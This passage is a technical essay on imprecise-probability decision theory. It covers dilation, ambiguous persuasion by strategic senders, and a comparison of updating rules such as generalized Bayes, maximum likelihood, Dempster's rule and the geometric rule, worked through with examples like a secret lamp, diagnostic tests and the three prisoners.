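An agent that stands to gain g or lose l stops if the left-hand side is at or below l/g under at least one measure. In the running example, the odds start at 1 and l/g is 1/2. A message therefore stops the agent if, under at least one measure, the sender was at least twice as likely to send it when H is false as when H is true. An agent that can rule this out for the remark about the weather will ignore the remark and act.

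If the sender wants every message it might send to stop the agent, at least one message must count in favour of H under some measures and against it under others. As with Walley's tosses, if one message lowers the probability of H under some measure, another message must raise it under the same measure. For the second message to stop the agent too, it must lower the probability of H under a different measure. The agent doesn't have to think these two interpretations of the second message equally likely, only to include both in its set.

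*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) gives a similar condition for medical tests. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it is positive in an ill patient, and its specificity is the probability that it is negative in a healthy one. If the two add up to one, the result is unrelated to the illness. Studies often fail to determine these figures exactly because they compare the test with another imperfect test. The paper proves that the test dilates the probability of illness if and only if the study allows both a pair of figures that adds up to one and a pair that doesn't.

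Uncertainty about a test's accuracy is therefore not enough. Suppose a test has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. A clinician who starts with a 1/2 probability of illness ends up between 0.70 and 0.75 after a positive result and between 0.13 and 0.30 after a negative one. Both results leave the probability imprecise, but the clinician knows that a positive one raises it and a negative one lowers it. Their definition of dilation also covers cases where the test is either useless or informative in the expected direction. In those cases, a positive result can't lower the probability of illness, so it can't stop a clinician from treating. For either result to be able to do that, the study must allow some pairs of sensitivity and specificity that add up to less than one and others that add up to more.

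This can happen with a test that meets benchmarks health authorities used for rapid COVID-19 tests. In one of Obradović and Ziegler's examples, such a test agrees with 80% of a reference test's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The reference test never gives a false positive but detects only 61% of ill patients. By their formulas, the new test could have anything from a sensitivity of 0.49 and a specificity of 0.27 to a sensitivity of 0.50 and a perfect specificity. If a clinician starts with a probability of illness of 1/2, it becomes 0.40–1 after a positive result and 0.33–0.66 after a negative one. Obradović and Ziegler also reanalyse an influential study of chest scans for COVID-19 and find its data consistent with dilation.

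Suppose that, compared with no treatment, treatment gains 4 if the patient is ill and loses 3 if not. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 0.43. A clinician who follows the unanimity rule, with no treatment as the status quo, would treat the patient if there were no test, but won't treat after either test result. A colleague could therefore prevent the treatment by ordering the test and reporting the result honestly. This wouldn't work on the clinician in Obradović and Ziegler's own model, who uses maximin and regards untreated illness as the worst outcome. As in the dam example, the worst case is worse if nothing is done, so that clinician treats after either result.

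### Why cherry-picking is different

A sender can also discourage the agent by showing it only the unfavourable evidence. Economists have studied this with receivers who have a single prior. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can hide any of its observations from a receiver who doesn't know how many there were. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs extra experiments in private and chooses which outcomes to disclose. The receiver may suspect that it hasn't seen everything, so it may not take the disclosed results at face value.

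Suppose the sender has a test of H that is right 70% of the time. It runs the test three times and shows the agent one negative result if it gets any. An agent that treats this as the result of a single test lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.3 and stops. But three tests produce at least one negative result 66% of the time if H is true and 97% if it is false. An agent that knows what the sender is doing therefore lowers the probability only to 0.40, and acts.

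If the agent knows the sender's policy but not how many tests it ran, a negative result leaves the probability of H between 0.3 and 0.5. The lower end is 0.3 because the sender may have run only one test, and the upper end approaches 0.5 as the number of tests grows. This range can still stop the agent in the running example, but the negative result doesn't raise the probability of H under any measure. The cherry-picking sender can stop the agent only if it has a negative result to show. If it shows nothing, the agent infers that every test was positive, which puts the probability of H at 0.7 or higher, and so it acts.

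## What a strategic sender can gain, and what limits it

Some of a sender's power does not depend on dilation, because a sender can also discourage an agent with a single prior, though only up to a limit.

### The limit for an agent with one prior

Suppose an agent gives H a single prior probability h, acts only if the probability of H is above a threshold t, and knows how the sender's messages depend on H. Let q be the probability that the message stops it. After a message that stops the agent, the probability of H is at most t, and after any other message it is at most 1. By the law of total probability, these later values average to h, so

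h ≤ q · t + (1 − q) · 1

which rearranges to

q ≤ (1 − h) / (1 − t)

In the running example, h is 1/2 and t is 1/3, so the limit is 3/4, as in the previous section. The lamp signal from that section can also reach the limit for other bets, if the sender adjusts how often the lamp shows red when H is true. Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion, following 2011 work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

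The limit depends on the bet. The four bets below are the ones compared earlier, each worth 0.5 to an agent with a prior of 1/2:

| Gain if H is true | Loss if H is false | Highest probability of stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 88% |
| 11 | 10 | 95% |

A more confident agent is harder to stop. With a prior of 0.8, the limit for the running example's bet falls from 75% to 30%.

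Being stopped this way does not lower the agent's expected utility. In the running example, the agent acts only in the quarter of cases where the message proves H, and gains 2 each time. Its expected utility is therefore 0.5, the same as if it had received no message and acted every time. By contrast, the secret lamp reduces expected utility from 0.5 to 0 for an agent that uses generalized Bayes' rule with either maximin or the unanimity rule.

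### Ambiguous persuasion

*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) develops a general theory of what a sender can achieve with codes like the lamp's. In its opening example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic that may not work. If the physician knows how to read the company's studies, the company succeeds at most p₀/p* of the time, where p₀ is the prior probability that the generic is ineffective and p* is the probability at which the physician would be indifferent between the drugs. This is the one-prior limit again, written in terms of the generic failing. If the physician doesn't know which result means "effective" and uses maximin with generalized Bayes' rule, the company succeeds every time.

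In the model, the sender and receiver share a single prior and both use maximin. A code specifies how likely each message is in each state of the world. The sender designs several codes and gives them to a trusted third party, who picks one by drawing a ball from an urn of unknown composition. Both parties then see the message, but neither knows which code produced it. The receiver updates by generalized Bayes' rule, which gives one posterior for each code, and then chooses an action.

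Beauchêne and colleagues prove that the sender can produce a collection of posteriors exactly when, under each code taken separately, they average to the prior, with weights that can differ from code to code. Both of the lamp's codings meet this condition, since their posteriors of 0 and 1 average to the prior of 1/2. But if the prior is 1/8, no code can have posteriors of only 1/4 and 3/4, because both are higher than the prior.

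Ambiguity also creates a problem for the sender, who doesn't know which code will apply. Beauchêne and colleagues illustrate this with a physician who can prescribe a rival's generic, the company's old drug or its new one. These choices are worth −1, 0 and 1 to the company. The physician prefers the generic if the probability that the new drug is highly effective is below 1/4, the new drug if it is above 3/4, and the old drug in between. The prior is 1/2. The best the company can do with one code is to produce posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, which gives it an expected payoff of 1/2 if the physician breaks ties in its favour. Now suppose that it uses two codes:

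| | Chance of "low" | Posterior after "low" | Chance of "high" | Posterior after "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Second code | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the physician knew that the first code applied, they would prescribe the generic after "low". But because the second code might apply, the generic's worst case is no better than the old drug, so the physician prescribes the old drug. The company's expected payoff is therefore 2/3 under the first code, but it is still only 1/2 under the second, and a company that uses maximin counts only the lower figure.

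The solution is to use synonyms, which are different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of posteriors. The company adds two spare messages, "low*" and "high*". Whichever ball is drawn, it uses the first code 90% of the time and the second code 10% of the time. If the first ball is drawn, it uses the original messages with the first code and the spare messages with the second. If the second ball is drawn, it swaps the two sets of messages. Either version of "low" could still mean a posterior of 0 or 1/4, so the physician's choices don't change. The company now expects 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65 whichever ball is drawn, and it can approach 2/3 by raising the 90% towards 100%.

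The main result generalizes this example. A sender can get as close as it likes to the payoff from its most favourable code, while the receiver reacts to all the codes at once. The sender never needs more than two codes. Beauchêne and colleagues also show that, outside some special cases, an ambiguous device can be optimal and beat any code used alone only if it includes different messages that lead to the same action, as the lamp's red and blue do.

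Their result most relevant to paralysis concerns a sender whose favourite action is also the receiver's safest, meaning the one with the highest worst-case payoff. With any finite number of states and actions, such a sender can make the receiver choose that action every time. Doing nothing is the safest action in the running example but not in the dam example, where acting has the better worst case. If the agent follows the unanimity rule, a sender that wants the status quo can get it even when it isn't the safest action. The sender can use the same construction to make the agent's set include, for each state, a probability that makes that state nearly certain. The agent will then keep the status quo as long as each alternative does worse than it in some state.

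According to Beauchêne and colleagues, Bose and Renou (2014) show that a designer can bring about a wider range of outcomes by adding a stage of ambiguous communication before a mechanism, such as an auction or a vote. Kellner and Le Quement (2018) study senders who can't commit to a code, and find that ambiguous messages can improve communication and benefit both sender and receiver.

### An agent that plans before the message

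In all these results, the receiver decides what to do only after seeing the message. Cheng instead considers a receiver that is dynamically consistent, meaning that after a message it does what its best plan made beforehand prescribed. An agent facing the lamp has four simple plans, and their expected utilities depend on which coding applies:

| Plan | If red means H is true | If red means H is false |
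|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |
| Act only after red | 1 | −0.5 |
| Act only after blue | −0.5 | 1 |

The plan to always act has the best worst case, and choosing between plans at random doesn't improve on it. The lamp therefore never stops an agent that keeps to its plan.

Cheng's theorem extends this to any number of states and actions. If sender and receiver both use maximin, share a single prior and agree on which codes are possible, and the receiver is dynamically consistent, then ambiguous messages gain the sender nothing over ordinary persuasion. To see why, write V(f, c) for the receiver's expected utility from plan f under code c. The receiver chooses the plan with the highest minimum over the possible codes, and V is linear in both the plan and the code once each set includes mixtures. Sion's minimax theorem then lets us exchange the order of the two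 operations:

max over f of min over c of V(f, c) = min over c of max over f of V(f, c)

It follows that the receiver's chosen plan f* is also a best response to some single code c* in the set. Now let S(f, c) be the sender's expected payoff. A maximin sender values the ambiguous device at

min over c of S(f*, c) ≤ S(f*, c*)

But the sender could have announced c* alone, and f* would still have been a best plan for the receiver. So the right-hand side is at most what the sender can get from ordinary persuasion. In the lamp example, c* could be a code under which the colour is unrelated to H, which explains why the agent acts as if it had learned nothing.

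The proof depends on the sender's aversion to ambiguity. Cheng shows that a sender who is less averse than the receiver can sometimes gain. The sender gains at every level of aversion below the receiver's if and only if, with the receiver's plan held fixed, some other code would make the sender better off than the best ordinary code without making the receiver worse off. No such code exists in his voter example.

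A more direct argument gives the same limit in the running example, whatever the sender's attitude to ambiguity. Always acting guarantees the agent 0.5. Suppose a plan stops the agent with probability q under some code. The agent never gains more than 2 by acting, so the plan gives it at most 2(1 − q) under that code. If q is above 3/4, this is less than 0.5, and a maximin agent rejects the plan. So the sender can't stop the agent more than three quarters of the time under any code the agent takes into account.

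These arguments assume that the agent starts with an exact prior. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, extends the theorem to agents that start with a set of priors, but only when there are two states and two actions. The original proof doesn't carry over in general because the agent's plan may be best only against a mixture of cases with different priors as well as different codes. The sender may then have no single code that would lead the agent to the same plan. Cheng proves that the set of codes always contains one when there are two states and two actions, but the question is still open for larger problems.

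An imprecise prior makes the agent easier to stop by ordinary means. If the agent in the running example starts with a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for H, always acting guarantees it only 0.35. Setting 2(1 − q) equal to 0.35 gives a limit on q of 82.5% under the lowest prior, up from 75%.

### Less extreme aversion to ambiguity

Maximin gives full weight to the worst code. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, allow milder attitudes. In their model, each code has a weight μ, which both parties accept as the weight they would use if they didn't mind ambiguity. A party then ranks plans by

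the sum over codes of μ(c) · φ(V(f, c))

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. The more sharply φ bends downward, the more the party dislikes payoffs that vary from code to code, and maximin is the limiting case.

When the receiver has only two actions and is dynamically consistent, ambiguous messages provably never benefit the sender. The sender can gain only if some code gives both parties more than an ordinary code that the receiver would follow, even though the receiver would do better by disobeying the new code's recommendations. But with two actions, a receiver that doesn't respond optimally to its information either ignores it or does the opposite of what it should. More information can't help such a receiver, so no such code exists.

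Cheng and colleagues contrast this with a receiver they call inconsistent, which updates each code separately and chooses after the message. Their Theorem 8 covers problems where the receiver has a default action that the sender likes least, and switches to another only when a particular state becomes probable enough. The running example is one of these problems, because acting is the default that a hostile sender likes least, and doing nothing becomes the agent's best choice once the probability that H is false reaches 2/3. Suppose one action is safe, meaning its payoff is the same in every state. If the safe action isn't the default, a sender facing a sufficiently ambiguity-averse inconsistent receiver gains from ambiguity, under a condition on the prior that the running example meets. If the safe action is the default, the sender can't gain from ambiguity against any inconsistent receiver.

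Doing nothing is the safe action in the running example, so the lamp works, but how well it works depends on φ. Suppose the two codings have equal weight, the agent can randomize, and φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity. After either colour, the agent acts with the probability r that maximizes

½ φ(2r) + ½ φ(−r)

which is r = ln 2 / (3a), or 1 if that is smaller. The agent therefore stops with these probabilities:

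| Aversion to ambiguity, a | Probability that the lamp stops the agent |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The lamp works better than ordinary persuasion only if a is above about 0.92. It has no effect on an agent that is only slightly averse to ambiguity.

### When the agent has three or more options

When the receiver has more actions to choose from, ambiguity can also help the sender against a dynamically consistent receiver. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, and an investor then chooses between two productive investments and a speculative one. If the banks are healthy, both prefer the second productive investment. If the banks are unhealthy, the regulator wants the investor to choose the first productive investment, but the investor prefers to speculate, and will do so if the probability that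 the banks are healthy is below 1/5.

The regulator's best ordinary test always gives an unhealthy banking sector a bad report, and gives a healthy one a bad report a quarter of the time. This keeps the probability of healthy banks at 1/5 after a bad report, which is just enough to prevent speculation. The test is equivalent to using a fully revealing test with probability 3/4 and a useless test, which always gives a bad report, with probability 1/4. As long as the investor doesn't speculate, the revealing test gives each party 1.5 and the useless one gives each party 0.5, so the regulator's expected payoff is 1.25.

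Now suppose the investor treats the choice between these two tests as ambiguous. It behaves as if each test's weight were proportional to

μ(c) · φ′(V(f, c))

and since φ′ is higher where payoffs are lower, it gives the useless test more than its real share. With φ(x) = ln(x + 5), the regulator can use the revealing test with probability 0.78 while the investor behaves as if the probability were 0.75. The regulator's expected payoff rises to 1.28, and the investor also does better than under the ordinary test.

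This kind of gain requires the sender and the agent to have some common interest, but even a sender that only wants inaction can share enough interest with the agent. Suppose H is false with probability 0.2 and can be true in two ways, each with probability 0.4. Action A gains 2 in the first way and loses 1 otherwise, while action B gains 3 in the second way and loses 1 otherwise. Without a message, the agent chooses B. Ordinary persuasion can stop the agent from acting at most 48% of the time. To reach that limit, the sender recommends inaction whenever H is false, in 40% of the cases where A would gain, and in 30% of the cases where B would gain.

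Suppose the sender instead recommended inaction in 80% of the cases where A would bring a gain and never where B would. If the agent obeyed, it would do nothing 52% of the time, and its expected utility would rise from 1.32 to 1.36 because it would miss only the smaller gains. This code fails on its own because an agent that was advised not to act would choose A. But by Cheng and colleagues' results, an ambiguity-neutral sender can combine such a code with a worse one and stop an ambiguity-averse agent from acting somewhat more than 48% of the time. If this agent used maximin and generalized Bayes' rule, hidden coding would stop it every time.

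### Senders that know the code or can't commit to one

The sender in these models commits to a set of codes without knowing which will apply, but a hostile sender may know. Cheng and colleagues consider a sender that does, facing a dynamically consistent receiver that is aware of this. The sender could always announce the best ordinary code, so in equilibrium it must get at least that code's payoff under every code the receiver still thinks possible. But the receiver's response is also a best response to some mixture of those codes, and the sender's average payoff over that mixture can't exceed the best ordinary code's payoff. The sender must therefore get exactly that payoff under each of them, so it gains nothing from ambiguity.

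The lamp stops an agent that uses generalized Bayes' rule with maximin or the unanimity rule just as well when the sender knows the code. Both colours stop that agent under either coding, so the sender has no reason to prefer one, and the agent can't infer the coding from the sender's motive.

The sender's ability to commit matters more. Suppose the sender can show either colour whatever the truth, and the agent knows that the sender wants it not to act. If one colour were more likely to stop the agent, the sender would show that colour whether or not H was true. A single-prior agent that understands this never stops, so without commitment the sender's success rate falls from 75% to 0%. An agent with a set of measures can reason the same way, and no dilation occurs if all its measures treat the colour as unrelated to H.

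Uncertainty about the sender's motive can take the place of commitment. Suppose the agent thinks that the sender is friendly with probability w. A friendly sender would report the truth in a code the agent can't read, while a hostile one would choose a colour at random. For the agent, the lamp is then a message of unknown direction with accuracy

w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2

When w is 1/3, this reaches 2/3, the accuracy needed to stop the agent in the running example. A hostile sender that knows nothing about H can therefore stop the agent every time if the agent assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to the sender trying to help.

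An agent that plans ahead with maximin has better protection. The direct argument for the limit of 3/4 works even if the sender doesn't commit and the agent doesn't know the sender's motive, but the agent's prior for H must be accurate and the sender's real code must be among those the agent considers. If the agent is instead certain that red is an honest warning that H is false, a hostile sender can show red every time, and the agent will always stop.

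Ordinary persuasion can still work on an agent that resists dilation, if the agent responds to messages it knows how to interpret. In the running example, a sender that openly commits to a code can stop the agent three quarters of the time. The agent loses nothing on average by stopping, but people who depend on it to act may lose a lot.

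## Updating rules that keep, weigh or drop measures

Generalized Bayes' rule keeps every measure that gives the message a positive probability, even if that probability is very low. Other rules treat the message as evidence about the measures, and drop or give less weight to those that predicted it badly. Dilation requires different measures at the two ends of the range, so a rule that drops enough measures can prevent it.

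### Keeping the best predictors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maximum-likelihood updating in 1993. After a message m, the agent keeps only

M*(m) = the measures p in M for which p(m) is highest

and conditions each of them on m. As in ordinary statistics, the idea is to trust the hypothesis that best explains the data. Gilboa and Schmeidler also gave the rule a pessimistic reading, under which the agent judges its options as if the best possible outcome would have followed had the message not come.

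Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, offers a compromise for agents that don't want to drop so much. The agent conditions the measures in

M_α(m) = all mixtures αp + (1 − α)q, with p in M*(m) and q in M

where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1. This is generalized Bayes' rule when α is 0 and maximum likelihood when α is 1. In between, the whole set shrinks towards its best predictors.

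The secret lamp, whose colour reveals whether H is true by a coding the agent doesn't know, shows what these rules do. Let h be the probability of H, and let c be the probability that red means H is true. Then

P(red) = ch + (1 − c)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + c(2h − 1)

If h is 1/2, the last term disappears and every measure gives red a probability of 1/2. The agent has no reason to drop any of them, so its range for H widens to 0–1 and it stops, as it does under generalized Bayes' rule.

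If h is 0.6, each colour is most probable under the coding on which that colour means H is true. The agent keeps only that coding, which is c = 1 after red and c = 0 after blue, so either colour makes the agent certain that H is true. If h is 0.4, the same reasoning shows that either colour makes the agent certain that H is false.

| Probability of H before the lamp | Generalized Bayes' rule | Relative maximum likelihood, α = 0.4 | Maximum likelihood |
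|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

In the running example, acting is worth 0.2 when the probability of H is 0.4, so the agent would have acted without the lamp. Maximum likelihood stops it under more decision rules than dilation does, because it sets the probability of H to 0, where no agent with a sensible decision rule would act. An agent that uses minimax regret still acts after dilation has widened its range to 0 to 1.

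The other party to the bet can also make money from this. That party offers the bet and, once the agent accepts, switches on the lamp. The agent is now certain that it will lose 1, so it will pay 0.9 to cancel. The agent has lost 0.9 for certain and learned nothing it can use. With a prior of 0.6 the danger is recklessness, because an agent that is certain of H will accept a bet that risks a million to win a penny.

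These results can depend on tiny differences. If h is 0.51, the two codings give red probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and maximum likelihood makes the agent certain because of that small gap. Cheng compares his rule with one from Epstein and Schneider, which keeps a measure if its probability for the message is at least a fraction λ of the highest. If λ is 0.9 and h is 0.51, the agent keeps every measure. This is a more sensible response to such weak evidence, but it leaves the agent fully dilated.

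Relative maximum likelihood does better when the prior is 0.6. The agent acts if α is above 1/4, and its range still includes 0.6 if α is at most 1/2. Setting α to 0.4, for example, therefore keeps the agent from being stopped without making it certain of anything. When the prior is 0.4 or 0.5, however, the lower end of the range is 0 for every α below 1, and the agent stops.

### Codes that leave nothing to drop

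A sender can defeat these rules by making its messages equally probable under every coding. Cheng shows this with the drug company from Beauchêne and colleagues, which persuades a physician using two codes and some spare messages. In that example, the message "low" has a probability of 0.30 if the first ball was drawn and 0.05 if the second was. The physician prescribes the old drug after "low" only because the second ball might have been drawn. A physician who uses maximum likelihood drops that possibility and prescribes the rival's generic. Cheng finds that any α above 0 has the same effect and leaves the company worse off than ordinary persuasion would.

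The company can repair the scheme by using its more favourable code 60% of the time instead of 90%. "Low" then has a probability of 0.20 whichever ball was drawn, so the physician keeps both possibilities for every value of α. The company expects 0.60. This is less than the 2/3 it could approach if the physician used generalized Bayes' rule, but more than the 0.50 it gets from ordinary persuasion.

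The same repair works in the running example. Suppose h is 0.6. One colour is the warning, which appears whenever H is false and in a sixth of the cases where H is true. The other colour appears the rest of the time. The warning has a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so each colour has a probability of 0.5 whichever one is the warning. An agent that doesn't know which is which therefore can't drop either possibility. The probability of H is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if the colour it sees is the warning, and 1 if not. The range is 0.2 to 1 after either colour, so the agent stops.

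More confident agents require more colours. If h is 0.9, seven are enough. Each colour has a probability of 1/7 under every coding, and each coding uses a different colour as the warning. Seeing the warning colour lowers the probability of H to 0.3. With enough colours, this method stops a maximum-likelihood agent at any prior below 1, as long as the agent knows nothing about the coding.

### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

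Two older rules work directly with lower and upper probabilities. The first comes from Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s, and Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the second in 1977 as an alternative:

Dempster's rule: U(A | B) = U(A and B) / U(B)

Geometric rule: L(A | B) = L(A and B) / L(B)

For each rule, the other bound follows from L(A | B) = 1 − U(not A | B). Generalized Bayes' rule uses the smallest or largest ratio that any single measure gives, whereas in these formulas the numerator and denominator can come from different measures.

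*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, by the statisticians Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng, illustrates the difference with an invented election poll. The poll asks people whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump and which party they identify with, and some skip one or both questions. Suppose we learn that a voter is a Democrat. Dempster's rule keeps everyone who might be a Democrat, including those who skipped the party question, while the geometric rule keeps only those who said they were Democrats. In the first version of the poll below, 40% answer both questions and 20% answer neither. In the second, 48% answer both and 4% answer neither. In both versions, the rest answer only one question, split equally between the two.

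| Answered neither question | Clinton's support before | Generalized Bayes' rule | Dempster's rule | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 4% | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

The numbers are the same if the voter is a Republican. Generalized Bayes' rule dilates Clinton's support in both versions. Dempster's rule dilates it slightly in the first and narrows it in the second, while the geometric rule does the reverse.

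This opposition is a general fact. Caprio and Seidenfeld call it constriction when every possible result puts the new range inside the old one. They restate a theorem of Gong and Meng's about observations with two possible results, each with a positive lower probability. If such an observation dilates an event under the geometric rule, it constricts the event under Dempster's rule, and the reverse also holds. The set must contain every measure that respects its lower probabilities, and those must satisfy

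L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) for all events A and B

The proof is short. Dempster's lower bound can be written as

L(A | B) = (L(A or not B) − L(not B)) / (1 − L(not B))

By the inequality, the numerator is at least L(A) − L(A and not B). If the geometric rule strictly dilates A, then L(A and not B) is less than L(A) · L(not B), so the numerator is greater than L(A) · (1 − L(not B)). Dempster's lower bound is therefore above L(A). The same steps applied to "not A" show that the upper bound falls.

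Cheng (2021) notes in *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* that maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule coincide under the same condition on the set. The poll and the three prisoners satisfy it, but the lamp doesn't. At a prior of 0.6, Dempster's formula gives H a range of 1/3 to 1 after either colour instead of certainty. That still stops the agent, because its threshold is 1/3. The geometric rule gives 0 to 1. At a prior of 1/2, both rules give 0 to 1, so an agent can't count on one of them to narrow a range that the other dilates.

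### Sure loss for the three prisoners

In the three-prisoners problem, where A doesn't know how the guard chooses between true answers, generalized Bayes' rule widens A's chance of a pardon from 1/3 to the range 0 to 1/2. The other rules give single numbers. For the answer "B",

Dempster's rule: U(A has the pardon and the guard names B) / U(the guard names B) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2

Geometric rule: L(A has the pardon and the guard names B) / L(the guard names B) = 0 / (1/3) = 0

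and in each case the other bound is the same. As in the poll, Dempster's rule keeps the case where A has the pardon because the guard could have named B in that case, whereas the geometric rule drops it because the guard could have named C.

Each rule gives the same answer whether the guard names B or C, so A's chance is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2 under Dempster's rule and to fall to 0 under the geometric rule. Gong and Meng trace this problem to contradictory assumptions about the guard. After "B", Dempster's rule assumes that he always names B when he can, and after "C", that he always names C when he can. The geometric rule assumes the opposite in each case, so no guard could fit both of either rule's assumptions.

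An agent that bets on these probabilities will lose money whatever happens. Suppose it uses Dempster's rule. Before the guard speaks, it pays 0.65 for a ticket worth 1 if A has no pardon, since it thinks this 2/3 likely. Whichever prisoner the guard then names, it pays 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if A has a pardon. It has spent 1.10 on two tickets that together pay 1, so it loses 0.10. With the geometric rule, it first pays 0.30 for the ticket that A has a pardon and later 0.95 for the ticket that A has none, so it loses 0.25.

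Generalized Bayes' rule can't cause a sure loss because, under the law of total probability, no measure can move in the same direction after every result. For this reason, Walley and others regard the rule as the only coherent way to update a set.

Relative maximum likelihood can avoid both problems here. After either name, it gives A a chance of pardon between α/(1 + α) and 1/2. A bet on the pardon that gains 3 or loses 1 is favorable only if the chance is above 1/4, so the agent accepts it if α is above 1/3. The range still includes the original 1/3 if α is no higher than 1/2. If α is 0.4, for example, the range is 0.29 to 0.50, which is wider than before, but the agent still accepts the bet.

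### The assumption behind each rule

Gong and Meng argue that choosing an updating rule means choosing an assumption about how information goes missing. They describe Dempster's rule as optimistic in A's case, the geometric rule as pessimistic and generalized Bayes' rule as conservative. A fourth approach is to assume that the guard chooses at random, which leaves A's chance at 1/3, but the story doesn't support this assumption either.

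They also criticize generalized Bayes' rule for combining incompatible assumptions, because no single guard could put A's chance at the same end of its range whichever answer he gave.

The right assumption may depend on which reports the agent could have received. In the example of the boxer, the wrestler and the fair coin, the witness's report of a match widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the interval [0, 1] under generalized Bayes' rule. Dempster's rule keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and also gives the boxer a 1/2 chance of winning, although the agent had no idea who would win.

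Gong and Meng describe two things the witness might mean. He may have seen both events and noticed that their results happened to match. He could then just as well have reported a mismatch, and generalized Bayes' rule is reasonable. Or he may know that the coin somehow decides the fight. In that case a mismatch was never possible, and the fight does have even odds, which is the result Dempster's rule gives. Gong and Meng credit Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's ideas into a theory of evidence, with the point that conditioning needs a protocol, a statement of what the agent could have learned.

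How much a sure loss matters depends on what the probabilities are for. If lower and upper probabilities are prices at which the agent will bet, Gong and Meng find a sure loss unacceptable and dilation much less worrying, because a wider range only keeps the agent out of the later bet. If the range is an estimate of some true probability, like a confidence interval, they think dilation is more troubling than sure loss.

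### Conditioning can add measures

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that an agent that keeps and conditions every measure, then judges by the worst case, behaves as if it had started with a larger set. In effect, it allows a different measure to be the worst for each message.

In the lamp case with h at 1/2, the worst measure after red is the one on which red means H is false, and the worst after blue is the one on which blue means H is false. Joining the red half of the first to the blue half of the second produces a measure on which H is certainly false. The agent's own measures all give H a probability of 1/2, but seen from before the message, the agent behaves as if H might have probability 0.

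In Lim's example, a new policy's effect in a study is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and its effect elsewhere can differ from that by up to 1. The agent believes that the effect elsewhere is zero on average. It must commit in advance to approving or rejecting the policy, whatever the data show. Under its original set of measures, approval has an expected effect of exactly zero, which ties with rejection. If the agent instead averages the worst cases after each possible result, approval has an expected loss of 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy of the data. At an accuracy of 0.9 the loss is 0.8, so the agent commits to rejection. The expected loss from approval increases as the data become more accurate.

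Lim proves exactly when this can't happen, assuming that all the measures agree on how probable each message is. Roughly, the agent must be uncertain only about how to divide probability among hypotheses that the data can't distinguish, and it must make that division separately within each group of such hypotheses. The belief that the policy's effect averages zero breaks this condition by linking the groups. In the lamp example, the belief that H is 50% likely also breaks it by linking cases that would produce red with cases that would produce blue. Lim recommends combining conditioning with a worst-case rule only when the condition holds.

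### Partial trust in the source

An agent can also keep all its measures but give the message less weight. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, develop this idea for an agent with a single prior. The agent has an official account of how probable each message is in each state, σ, and trusts it to a degree τ between 0 and 1. If the account is wrong, the agent expects messages to follow another pattern, ρ. After a message s, the probability of each state is proportional to

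its prior probability × (τ · σ(s | state) + (1 − τ) · ρ(s | state))

Noor and Yang arrive at this formula by giving up one property of ordinary Bayesian updating. If an agent fully trusts a source, making a message ten times less likely in every state doesn't change its effect, because only the ratios of its probabilities across states matter. An agent whose trust is incomplete starts to doubt the source when a message is unlikely in every state. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unlikely that it suggests a scam.

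Their agent has no credal set, but an agent that has one can apply the formula to each measure in it. Consider the case where h is 1/2 and the agent sees the secret lamp. If the agent thinks the colour would be random if the account were wrong, τ plays the same part as the probability that the sender is friendly did earlier. The agent then keeps acting only if it distrusts the lamp a great deal, with τ below 1/3.

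Distrust also weakens honest warnings. Suppose an agent with a single prior of 1/2 for H hears a warning that, by the official account, has probability 0.8 if H is false and 0.2 if H is true. Complete trust in the account would lower the probability of H to 0.2. With τ at 0.9, and a probability of 1/2 for the warning if the account is wrong, it falls to 0.23 and the agent rightly stops. If the warning were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, complete trust would still give 0.2, but the distrustful agent would get 0.36 and act. Someone who wants an agent to ignore a sound warning can therefore try to have it arrive in an unusual form.

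### Which messages each rule withstands

The table below compares the rules on five messages. In the first two and the last, the agent faces the bet from the running example and starts with a probability of 1/2 for H. The bet on A's pardon gains 3 if A is pardoned and loses 1 if he is not. The bet against it gains 2 if A is not pardoned and loses 3 if he is, so its expected gain is positive only when the probability of no pardon is above 0.6.

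| Message | Generalized Bayes' rule | Relative maximum likelihood, α = 0.4 | Maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret lamp | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
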